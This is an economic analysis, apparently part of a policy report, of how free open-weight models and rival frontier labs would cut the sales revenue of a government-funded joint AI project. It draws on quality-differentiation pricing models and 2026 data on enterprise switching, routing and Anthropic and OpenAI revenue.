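A customer who can use a good model for free will pay no more for a better one than the improvement is worth to them. Free models can therefore lower the price of the best model even if nobody switches to them. A standard economic model of products that differ in quality gives a first idea of how much income a joint project could lose this way. The worked numbers are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of a real market.

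### The price of being slightly better

In *Monopoly and Product Quality*, Mussa and Rosen (1978) give each customer a number θ (theta) for how much they care about quality. A product of quality q is worth θq to a customer, who gains θq − p by buying it at price p. Suppose θ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among potential customers, each buys at most one unit, and serving them costs nothing. Quality is then measured in money, since q is the most the keenest customer (θ = 1) would pay.

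If the project is the only seller, a customer buys when θq is at least p, which means when θ is at least p/q. The share of customers who buy is 1 − p/q, so the revenue per potential customer is

p × (1 − p/q)

This is largest when p = q/2. Half the potential customers buy at that price, and the project earns q/4 for each potential customer.

Now suppose someone publishes a free model of lower quality r. Every customer can gain θr from it, so a customer buys the better model only if θq − p is at least θr, which means θ is at least p/(q − r). The calculation is the same as before with q − r in place of q, so the best price is (q − r)/2 and the revenue is (q − r)/4.

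If q = 100 and r = 90, half the potential customers still buy the best model, but its price falls from 50 to 5. Revenue per potential customer falls from 25 to 2.5, a loss of 90%. In general, the fraction of revenue lost is r/q. If the project kept its price at 50, it would lose every customer, because even the keenest gains only 10 from choosing the best model over the substitute.

A project that tracked only its customer numbers would miss this loss. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models cap what closed providers can charge "even in the absence of user migration". It cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored Chinese API prices since early 2025, including for customers who never used DeepSeek. In *Edition 15* of a newsletter on AI, the analyst Patience (2026) also argues that open models can set the price without winning market share.

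If sales fund 50% of the project, a 90% fall in sales income would require governments to pay 90% more. If sales fund 10%, governments would have to pay 10% more. Customers, however, gain more than the project loses. In the example, their total gain rises by 33.75 per potential customer, while the project loses 22.5. Part of the increase comes from the half who bought nothing before and can now use the free model. If most customers live in member countries, those countries are better off overall, even though the project earns much less from sales.

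In Mussa and Rosen's paper, the seller of the best product also makes the cheaper ones. It deliberately makes the cheaper ones worse than their buyers would like, because otherwise customers who care more about quality would buy them instead of the expensive one. A joint project could do this with its own smaller models, but it can't control the quality of anyone else's.

The loss depends on r/q, which is hard to infer from a benchmark. If customers valued DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in proportion to their scores in CAISI's tests, a free V4 Pro would reduce the seller's revenue from GPT-5.5 by 94% for answering science questions but by 56% for rewriting programs.

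Small differences in quality also grow over long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right finishes 90% of such tasks, while a model that gets 99% right finishes 37%. A customer who pays only for finished work would value the second model about 40% as much as the first, although the two are almost equal on single steps. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to explain why a model trained to imitate another may do well on benchmarks but badly on long tasks.

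### When some tasks need the best model

The model above assumes that every customer finds the better product at least slightly more useful, but this isn't true of many real tasks. Once a model can sort a company's invoices correctly, a better model adds nothing for that task. A model that can't find a subtle fault in a chip design is useless for that job, however cheap it is. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), each buyer needs some minimum quality, and the highest price a seller can charge is proportional to the number of buyers whose minimum the model meets.

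Suppose the tasks customers want done are worth 100 in total, and the project could charge their full value if it were the only seller. Tasks worth 20 need the best model, and a free model does the rest equally well. The project's revenue then falls from 100 to at most about 20, a drop of 80%. The price of the hard tasks does not fall, because no other model can do them. If the project could charge only half the value of each task, its revenue would fall from 50 to 10, also a drop of 80%.

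Market growth can make up for this loss. If the market becomes five times larger and a fifth of its value still needs the best model, the project earns 100 again. In the first model, with r at 90% of q, the market would have to become ten times larger. But the value of the hard tasks has to grow with the rest of the market. If the market grew fivefold while their share of its value fell from 20% to 5%, the project would earn only 25. Their share tends to fall as free models improve, unless customers keep finding uses for new capabilities.

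Use of AI has grown much more than fivefold. Taboga estimates that on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, the four leading American companies' closed models handled nearly 40 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January 2025. Their share of its traffic fell from 64% to 23% over the same period. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that a price war may hurt margins but is increasing demand.

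These are token counts, but a project has to pay its bills in money. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one, so a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1%. If the elasticity were 1.1, halving the price would raise total spending by only about 7%. Demand may respond more strongly over several years, but on this estimate lower prices alone would not make the market worth five times as much. Most of that growth would have to come from new uses, including some that only better models make possible.

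### Telling the two pictures apart

The two explanations lead to opposite pricing decisions. If customers pay for a general difference in quality, the project has to cut its price or lose them all. If they pay because certain tasks need the best model, the project should keep its price, because cutting it from 50 to 5 would give up 90% of the income from tasks they would have used the model for anyway.

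The most useful evidence would come from the weeks after a strong open model appears. If the first picture is right, the price of the best model should fall roughly in proportion as the quality gap narrows, while about as many customers keep buying it. If the second is right, its price should hold while customers move whole kinds of work to the open model. A steady price alone proves little, because under the first picture the price would also hold steady if open models stayed the same distance behind.

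Prices so far fit the second picture somewhat better. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the price of economy models halves about every 1.1 years and that of mid-tier models about every 1.6 years, but found no clear decline for flagship models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the price of reaching a fixed score on a science benchmark, and found that it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. These findings are compatible because the flagship in the first paper is a new model each time. Any given level of ability soon becomes cheap, and companies then charge the old price for the next level.

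*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also supports the second picture. It found that customers tend to use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for cheaper, high-volume ones. It also found almost no relationship between a model's price and how much customers use it, and concluded that closed providers keep pricing power for critical work. That conclusion is too strong. More expensive models are usually also better, so a comparison across models cannot show what would happen if the price of one of them rose.

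Large price ratios can mislead in a similar way, by making a flagship seem to have more pricing power than it does. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that customers can get about nine tenths of a flagship's ability from a mid-range model for a sixth of the price. In the worked example, if the model of quality 90 sold for 0.91 instead of nothing, the best price for the model of quality 100 would be 5.45, also six times as much, but the leader would still earn 88% less revenue than it could alone.

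Later work by Demirer and colleagues, quoted in the German newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, is somewhat encouraging for frontier sellers. As prices fell during 2025, firms moved to more capable models, and the token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44. But cheap models were improving too, so a firm could have raised its score without paying for a flagship.

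The first picture is probably more accurate for everyday use, and the second for long and difficult work. A project's planners should therefore estimate how much of the market's value comes from the difficult work before they forecast revenue.

### Rivals that also charge

The worked example has one free model and no other seller. A real project would also compete with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Shaked and Sutton's *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) studies companies that first choose their quality and then their price, again with no serving costs. If two companies choose the same quality, each undercuts the other until both charge nothing. If they choose different qualities, both make money, and both make more as the better product improves, because they compete less directly. With three or more companies, all of them earn nothing.

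The table applies the same reasoning about prices to the earlier example. Each paid seller sets its best price given what the others charge.

| The project's situation | Its price | Share of customers it serves | Revenue per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 100, no rival | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Quality 100, paid rival at 90 | 6.45 | 65% | 4.16 |
| Quality 100, free model at 90 | 5 | 50% | 2.50 |
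| Quality 100, paid rival at 98, free model at 90 | 1.25 | 63% | 0.78 |
| Quality 95, paid rival at 100, free model at 90 | 0.71 | 29% | 0.20 |

A paid rival of quality 90 reduces the project's revenue almost as much as a free one, and a second company close to the frontier reduces it more than either. In the fourth row, removing the free model would raise the project's revenue only from 0.78 to 0.88. A treaty that restricted open-weight models but left other frontier companies in business would therefore add little to that revenue. Forethought's plan, which would require members' permission for all large training runs, would protect the revenue much better.

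A seller can also respond with a cheap model of its own. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) uses the same kind of customers as the worked example and adds a competitor that trains on the leader's outputs. The leader can always drive this competitor out of the market by releasing a smaller model, though this may cost more than it gains. The smaller model must offer at least as much quality for the money as the competitor's. If the competitor's model is free, as with open weights, the leader's smaller model must also be free and so earns nothing.

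Real frontier companies do better than the table suggests. Several compete closely yet still charge well above their serving costs. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones with the same measured intelligence, whereas in the simple model a closed seller could charge no more than a free rival of equal quality. Customers must therefore be paying for something that intelligence scores don't measure, or finding it hard to switch.

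### Switching costs, bundles and routing

A company that has built its software around one model has to test and adjust it again before using another. These switching costs mostly protect whichever seller arrives first. In the example with qualities 100 and 90, suppose switching costs a customer 5. If every potential customer already uses the project's model, the project can charge 7.5, keep 75% of them and earn 5.6 per potential customer, more than twice the 2.5 it would earn without switching costs. But a new joint project would start with no customers. If every potential customer already used the free model, the same switching cost would reduce the project's price to 2.5 and its revenue to about 0.6 per potential customer.

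A newcomer can use low prices to win customers who then stay. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a firm that builds a product on one developer's model and can later move to a competitor's. The longer the firm uses a model, the better it learns to adapt it, which makes staying cheaper than leaving. The developer does best to charge little at first and earn its money later if this learning is strong, but to charge a high fee at the start and accept losing the customer if it is weak. Charging little at first would leave a joint project with low income in its early years, when it also has to pay for its next training run.

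Xu and colleagues also examine subsidies for using AI, which matter here because several proposals promise member states' firms cheap access. Under some conditions, a subsidy leads a developer that would have charged a low fee to raise it by more than the subsidy, so customers pay more than they would have without it. Governments that oversee the project could forbid such increases, but this would limit the project's revenue.

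Customers often buy a whole service, not just a model. Taboga lists other things the service may include, such as software that lets the model carry out tasks, access to current information, reliable computers and a contract covering security and data. Publishing a model's parameters gives competitors none of these. In the worked example, if such extras made the project's service worth 110 to the keenest customer and hosts of the free model could not match them, the project's revenue would double from 2.5 to 5.

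Routing has the opposite effect. Suppose every customer has the same mix of tasks, and the extra value of using the better model is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across them. If customers have to choose one model for everything, the better model is worth an average of 5 more per task, so the project can charge 5 for every task. If they can route each task separately, the price that brings in the most revenue is still 5, but customers send the project only the half of their tasks where the better model adds the most value. The project's revenue, averaged over all tasks, falls from 5 to 2.5.

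Companies are building routing into their products. Patience reports that Google's Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for each job, and that Microsoft has released a small model for routing requests. Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that applications on OpenRouter often used several models at once. But OpenRouter is designed to make that easy, and Demirer and colleagues, who also used data from Microsoft's cloud, found that most firms still do most of their work with one model. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) presents a formal model of this market in which customers weigh price against delay and congestion, so a fast service with spare capacity can charge more.

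Serving costs, which the example sets at zero, can also change the result. If all models cost the same small amount to run, every price rises by that amount and the project's margin stays the same. But if the best model, with a quality of 100, costs 2 more to run than the free one, with a quality of 90, the project's best margin is 4, only 40% of customers buy, and it earns 1.6 instead of 2.5. A modest extra serving cost removes much of the income because the premium is already small.

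### Earning back the cost of a training run

The project can charge a premium only until a free model matches its own, so it has to recover its training cost before then. If a training run costs $6.6 billion, as the Blueprint projects for 2028, and a free model catches up after four months, the project needs $1.65 billion a month in income above its serving cost. It would need $2.2 billion a month with a three-month lead and about $0.8 billion a month with an eight-month lead.

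These figures are averages over the whole period. If the free model catches up at a steady rate, the quality gap shrinks steadily to zero, and so does the project's income in the first economic model. Income would then have to start at about $3.3 billion a month to average $1.65 billion.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) that OpenAI earned $6 billion in the four months when GPT-5 was its main model and spent about $4 billion on computing to serve customers. That left about $2 billion, or $0.5 billion a month, which is less than a third of what the project would need. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch, so GPT-5 probably did not pay for itself. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure". They note that within three months GPT-5 had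 arguably been overtaken by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is a closed model, not a free one.

To recover the cost of a single training run at OpenAI's gross margin of roughly 30%, the project would need sales of $5.5 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue was about that high in the third quarter of 2026, at $16.8 billion for the quarter, or $5.6 billion a month, according to Patience. The market may be much larger by 2028, and the project could have a higher margin, but it would still need sales on the scale of one of today's largest AI companies.

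The final training run is also only a small part of the cost of development. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's $5 billion research computing budget in 2024. The rest went on experiments and other work, including models that OpenAI never released. If the same proportion applied to a $6.6 billion run, research computing would cost about $66 billion in total. A project that followed others' discoveries could spend less on experiments, but it would probably reach the market later and have fewer months to charge a premium.

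A company can accept such losses if its investors believe that later models will make large profits. Sevilla and colleagues think such profits are quite possible, since revenue has been growing fast and research on one model helps with the next. A joint project could make the same argument to its governments, but they would have to finance several generations of models before knowing whether the market will pay for one.

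### A project no better than the free model

If the project's model is only as good as the free one, q equals r and the formula gives a price of zero, which in practice means the cost of serving the model. The project then earns no frontier premium, however many people use its model. In the last row of the table, the project's model is halfway in quality between the free model and the leader's, but the project still earns only an eighth as much as the leader.

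Such a project can still charge for things other than capability. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need documented data handling, audits and a supplier they can hold legally responsible, which a downloaded model doesn't provide. Suppose a fifth of potential customers value these guarantees at up to 20 and the rest place no value on them. The project would charge 10 for them and earn an average of 1 per potential customer. That is 40% of what a frontier leader would earn with a free model ten points behind, and the project would not need a frontier training run to earn it.

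Only guarantees that competitors cannot match will support such a price. A company that hosts an open model can sign contracts, keep data in the country and accept liability. A government can also run that model on its own computers, where no foreign supplier can switch it off. The project would have to offer something more, such as knowledge of how its developers trained the model or a promise of many years of support.

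The project may find it easier to charge for its model's origin. The best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one. A project that only matched the Chinese model would therefore still be ahead of any free model acceptable to customers who refuse Chinese software. If this lead were worth 10 points of quality, the project would earn 2.5 from each of these customers, as much as the frontier leader in the original example. It would lose that income as soon as an American or European developer published an open model as good as the Chinese one.

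## Which customers have switched and what revenue went with them

The pricing models predict that a good free substitute will force a frontier seller to cut its price or lose its easier work. Both happened in 2026, as large American companies moved work to open models and OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices. Yet the two companies' combined revenue rose about 2.6-fold between the first quarter and the third. The market grew so fast that any loss to open models slowed their growth rather than reducing their sales.

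### Firms that moved work

The telecommunications company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and plans to reach 70% within a year. These figures come from a *Financial Times* report of 27 September 2026, which 이 (2026) summarizes in Korean in *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서*. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day, so small price differences add up. It also trains open models further on its own data, and the resulting models match or beat closed models at some tasks.

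The New York Times' *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (2026) reports that AT&T has studied Chinese models but does not use them, and works with American alternatives such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. AT&T moved two fifths of its work to open models even though American ones trail further behind the frontier than Chinese ones, so frontier sellers may lose business even from customers who avoid Chinese software.

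The dating app Tinder's annualized AI spending rose from about $1 million in January to $10 million in July. It has started sending some requests from non-technical users to open models. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, does not want another tenfold rise, according to a Chinese account of the same article, 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). He considers today's frontier models good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks and sees no reason to keep paying for closed models once open ones reach that level.

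Tinder began to switch only after its bill had grown tenfold. Even if it moved half of its spending to open models, its closed suppliers could still earn several times what they earned in January. AT&T wants to hold its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. If the open share of its work rises from 40% to 70%, the closed share halves from 60% to 30%. At constant prices, AT&T could then double its total use of AI without paying closed sellers any more. Those sellers would keep their present income but lose the growth they had expected.

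These well-known cases also involve little money by the standards of frontier companies. Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model for complex work, costs $4 per million tokens of new input, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that sells investment research. If AT&T paid that price for every token it uses, it would spend about $66 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September. The true figure could be well above or below that, because output costs more and repeated input much less. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each. Losing one of them would cost Anthropic as much revenue as losing about thirty customers the size of AT&T.

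Some firms choose open models for reasons other than price. Digital Realty, a data-centre company, built an internal chat system on open models so that customer data never reaches an outside frontier model. Others worry that a closed model will be withdrawn. Developers told the reporter Stephanie Palazzolo that they had built applications on Anthropic's Fable 5 and that the model was withdrawn shortly after its release. Palazzolo's *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* links the new interest in open models to rapid changes in American AI policy as well as to rising costs.

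It is harder to say how common such moves are. Executives mentioned open models about six times as often in August and September 2026 as a year earlier, according to AlphaSense, which searches transcripts of earnings calls and investor conferences. The bank PNC, the logistics company C.H. Robinson and the manufacturer Siemens have discussed using them. The consulting firm PwC, however, said in August that it did not see open models in use at scale. PwC works closely with many large companies, but it also has an interest in the answer because it includes Claude in the services it sells to clients.

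### Routing in practice

Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* describes AT&T's in-house router, which scores models on thousands of benchmark tasks and moves a request from an open model to a premium one when the task seems to need it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the cost of some advanced tasks, such as coding, fell by as much as 56% while quality fell by 2%. If the open model costs a tenth as much as the premium one, a 56% saving means that about 62% of the spending moved away from the premium model.

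In a more extreme example from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, building a web browser cost over $10,000 with one top model and $1,339 with a mix of models. The top model's seller would have received at most 13% of what it could have earned from the whole job. This is close to the example in which a fifth of the work needs the best model and the project loses 80% of its revenue. Cursor benefits from showing that mixtures work well, because it built its own Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5.

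A router that picks the cheapest model at every step can end up spending more, because sellers charge about a tenth of the normal price for repeated input and the customer loses this discount when it switches models. Suppose an agent has built up 200,000 tokens of notes with a premium model priced at $4 per million tokens for new input and $0.40 for repeated input. Rereading the notes costs $0.08 per step. With a cheaper model at $1 per million, the first reading would cost $0.20 and each later one $0.02. On input costs alone, the switch breaks even at the third step and saves money from the fourth. Routing therefore threatens a frontier seller most at the start of a job, before the notes build up.

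Failed attempts can also cancel the saving from a cheap model. PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, compares models by the cost of a completed task, since a cheap model may need more tries. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while the best model costs $5 and succeeds nine times in ten. The cheap model costs $2 per completed task and the best one about $5.60. If checking each attempt also takes $10 worth of an employee's time, the costs rise to $22 and about $16.70, so the best model is cheaper. A joint project would therefore have its best chance of charging a premium for work that people have to check closely.

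These calculations help explain why estimates of customer loyalty differ so much. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argued that companies had built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so deeply into their software testing and compliance systems that changing the model would not dislodge it. AT&T's savings on coding suggest that this protection is weaker than it looked, because a company can keep its tools and procedures and still send more than half of the work done in them to another model.

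### Shares of firms, tokens and money

Estimates of the size of the shift range from a small minority of customers to more than half the market because they are based on different measures. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, which sells expense-management software and can see what its customers buy. Among Ramp customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that run open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated business purchases.

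Ramp's measure counts a firm that spends $10 with a host the same as one that spends $10 million. It can also miss companies that download a model and run it themselves or use one through a large cloud provider. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds offer Chinese open models, according to Newsquawk's *US companies are increasingly adopting open-weight Chinese AI models*. But some of the hosts Ramp tracks also sell closed models, so not every firm in the 6.1% has switched. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that many users reach Chinese models through paid hosts such as Featherless and OpenRouter, partly to keep their data in the United States.

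The shift looks much larger in token counts. Vercel, a platform for building websites and applications, runs a gateway that passes requests to many models. Open models handled 7% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Developers who use such a gateway can switch models easily, so they probably move sooner than most companies. Vercel and OpenRouter also benefit when customers believe they should use several models.

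Open models' share of tokens can greatly overstate their share of spending. If every open-model token on Vercel cost a tenth as much as a closed one, in line with Demirer and colleagues' price comparison, open models' share of spending would have risen from under 1% to about 11%. Closed models' share of tokens fell from 93% to 44% in those eight months, but their volume would still have grown if total traffic slightly more than doubled. On OpenRouter, closed models' volume grew even as their share fell.

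Spending surveys come closer to measuring what a project's budget would depend on, but their sponsors are not neutral. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 American decision-makers and estimated in November 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on models. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its survey predates almost all of the shift on Vercel.

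| Measure | What it counts | Whom it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Firms paying for model-serving platforms | Ramp customers that buy AI | 4.5% to 6.1%, January to July 2026 |
| Vercel | Tokens handled by open models | Developers using its gateway | 7% to 56%, December 2025 to August 2026 |
| OpenRouter | Tokens handled by four American companies' closed models | Users of its marketplace | 64% to 23%, January 2025 to July 2026 |
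| AT&T | AI workloads on open models | One large company | About 40%, with a target of 70% |
| Menlo Ventures | Spending on Anthropic's models | 495 American decision-makers | 40% in November 2025 |

Even customers who stay with a frontier company may not buy its best model. According to Ramp data cited in show notes on Podbean, a podcast site, Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens Anthropic sold through its API in the model's first month. Its successor, Fable 5.1, costs 2.5 times as much per token as Opus 5.5. At that ratio, 6% of tokens would bring in about 14% of API revenue if all the other tokens sold at the Opus price. The 6% figure is second-hand and covers a single month, and the model's withdrawal may have affected it. But it suggests that a project selling only its most advanced model would compete for a small part of a frontier company's revenue.

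### Frontier revenue over the same months

Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to documents described by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, citing the amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November before selling shares to the public. The third-quarter figure is slightly higher than the $16.8 billion in earlier reports.

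OpenAI is still privately held, so its figures come from leaks. Its revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. That growth implies revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have historically calculated revenue differently, so the totals below are approximate.

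| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $27.0 billion |

Combined revenue grew by about 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third. Over roughly the same months, open models grew from a small part of Vercel's traffic to more than half. Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which by the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier were together spending nine times as much, even counting those who had left or cut back.

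OpenAI's growth has since stalled. At the end of November, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) takes these figures from a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources. A rate of $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue could still be 25% higher than its third-quarter revenue, even though sales have not grown since September.

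### Why growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the revenue it added fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to nearly 50% in the same quarter, though it should have slowed too if the main cause were customers leaving for open models. This fits better with customers moving from one frontier company to another.

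Zvi Mowshowitz gives several reasons for such a move. Users disliked three successive versions of Opus, Fable's terms for retaining customer data were unpopular, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. Some people also think that customers use less AI in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own development. This warning concerns other frontier developers more than free models.

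Customers sometimes leave because their supplier has started to compete with them. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. OpenAI's own sales were flat in the autumn, which the *Wall Street Journal* report attributed at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, while Google's new Neon model was gaining users.

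Open models still had an indirect effect, because closed sellers have to bring their prices close to those of open models to keep ordinary work. They then use those lower prices to take customers from each other. OpenAI recovered in the third quarter partly by cutting prices aggressively. The Pragmatic Engineer found that OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.6 Luna cost about a hundredth as much as Anthropic's Opus 5 for a typical agent task, and about the same as DeepSeek. In revenue figures, the effect of price pressure from open models can't be separated from the effect of competition among closed sellers.

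Anthropic's spending on computing power also suggests that its customers were not leaving in large numbers. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. A company with falling demand would have less reason to pay extra for short-term capacity, although Anthropic may have used some of it for research.

### Whether lower prices pay for themselves

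Pressure on prices had been building for months. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Later in June, Anthropic paused a change that would have stopped subscribers from using their normal allowance in outside applications, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms*. An analysis carried by Euronext described reports that OpenAI was considering significant price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make similar ones.

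OpenAI and Anthropic both released cheaper models on 22 September. OpenAI told Mills that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna would cost its top business customers half as much as earlier versions. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5. Anthropic already sold Fable at a higher price than Opus, so it could cut the price of a strong model and still charge more for its most capable one. A company would price its models in roughly this way if only some tasks needed the best model.

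Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the average customer paid about 3.4% less for the same use. Opus 5.5 came out eight days before the third quarter ended, so most of its effect will appear in the fourth.

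By Demirer and colleagues' estimate of demand, a 3.4% price cut would have increased use by perhaps 4%, so it cannot explain revenue growth of 47%. Nearly all the growth must have had other causes, such as better models, new products and customers finding more work for AI to do. A joint project that cut its prices to match open models should not expect growth like Anthropic's.

OpenAI's autumn figures offer a rough second test. Its sales stayed flat for two months after it halved some prices, and *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blamed customers for not increasing their spending. If the cuts had applied to everything OpenAI sells, flat revenue would mean that use doubled, offsetting the cuts, which is close to what Demirer and colleagues would predict. But OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and advertising,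 and GPT-6.2 disappointed customers over the same period, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

Revenue can also hold steady while profit falls, because serving more tokens costs money. Suppose a model sells for $10 per million tokens and costs $4 to serve, for a margin of $6. After a 40% price cut, usage would have to rise 67% to keep revenue the same. If the serving cost stayed at $4, the margin would shrink to $2, and usage would have to triple to keep total profit the same. If the serving cost also fell by 40%, a 67% rise in usage would be enough to maintain profit.

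If use rose by 1.1% for each 1% cut in price, total use would rise by about 75%. Total profit above serving cost would then fall by about 42% if serving costs stayed the same, or rise by about 5% if they fell as fast as the price. A seller can therefore afford a price war only if it keeps making its models cheaper to run. PitchBook says an outsider can't tell from a price list whether a lower price reflects better technology or a subsidy. A joint project that matched its rivals' prices without their engineering would need a subsidy.

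Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. The company mainly blames its short-term computing contracts. But adding back the $600 million lost to price reductions, with use unchanged, would raise the margin to about 18%, so the reductions mattered too. OpenAI's operating loss rose from $12.3 billion to $13.5 billion in the same quarter. That loss exceeded its revenue, so most of it must have come from costs rather than price cuts.

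Some banks and traders are more optimistic. Mills reports that Citadel Securities, a trading firm, found that total spending on AI rose as tokens became cheaper. Morgan Stanley, one of the two lead underwriters of Anthropic's share sale, expects Chinese competition to increase demand for computing power by bringing in customers who could not afford AI before. That argument applies better to companies that sell chips than to frontier labs, because someone who uses DeepSeek on a rented server increases demand for computing power but pays nothing towards a frontier training run. Such demand could even make chips more expensive for a joint project.

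### How a joint project's customers would differ

Most of these cases involve American businesses that can change suppliers easily. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from usage-based charges, which customers can reduce without ending a contract. At the end of September, its customers had committed to pay it another $13.8 billion, less than eleven weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A ministry or hospital that signed a five-year agreement with a joint project would leave more slowly. It could still send new work elsewhere unless the contract guaranteed a minimum payment, and it could ask for a lower price at renewal.

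Public bodies would also have some of the same reasons as companies to choose open models. Digital Realty keeps sensitive data away from outside models, and a hospital has at least as much reason to do so. The project could let such customers run its model on their own computers, but every extra copy would increase the risk that someone steals the parameters. A business choosing a supplier for several years could also reasonably see political decisions as a risk. The withdrawal of Fable 5 upset developers who had built products on it, and under Forethought's plan a supermajority of governments would have to approve the release of each new model.

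Unlike Anthropic, a project that sold only models would not compete with customers such as Spellbook. Software companies might therefore accept a slightly weaker model from it if it promised to stay out of their markets. But the project would miss out on the extra model use that products like Claude Code generate, which is partly why Anthropic sells them.

The project would also need about 30,000 large customers to reach the $5.5 billion in monthly sales that would recover one 2028 training run in four months at a 30% margin. This assumes that each customer spends about $2.2 million a year, the average among the more than 11,900 customers that each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over twelve months. Few ministries or hospitals are likely to spend $2.2 million a year on AI, so public bodies alone could hardly provide that income.

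Growth in customers' spending protected Anthropic's revenue when customers switched, but it might not protect a public supplier's. If customers multiplied their spending on AI by nine and then sent half of it to open models, the frontier seller would still earn four and a half times as much as before. But if the customers were hospitals that could raise their AI budgets by only 5%, and they sent half of that spending elsewhere, the seller's income would fall by almost half.

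## Why member governments would keep paying or stop

A joint frontier project would depend on money from both customers and member governments. Customers pay for what a model can do today, and they leave when a cheaper one does it well enough. Governments may also pay for access that no foreign power can cut off, a say over the most powerful systems, or a way to keep researchers in their own countries, so the project could lose most of its customers and keep all its governments. Whether the governments stayed would depend on how the lost sales affected their budgets and on what each government thought it was buying.

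### How lost sales reach a treasury

If governments hold shares in the project, their profit falls much faster than its income. Suppose the project earns $10 billion a year above its serving costs and spends $8 billion of that developing the next model. A 20% fall in that income wipes out the $2 billion profit. A finance ministry that joined for the return then has no financial reason to buy shares in the next round.

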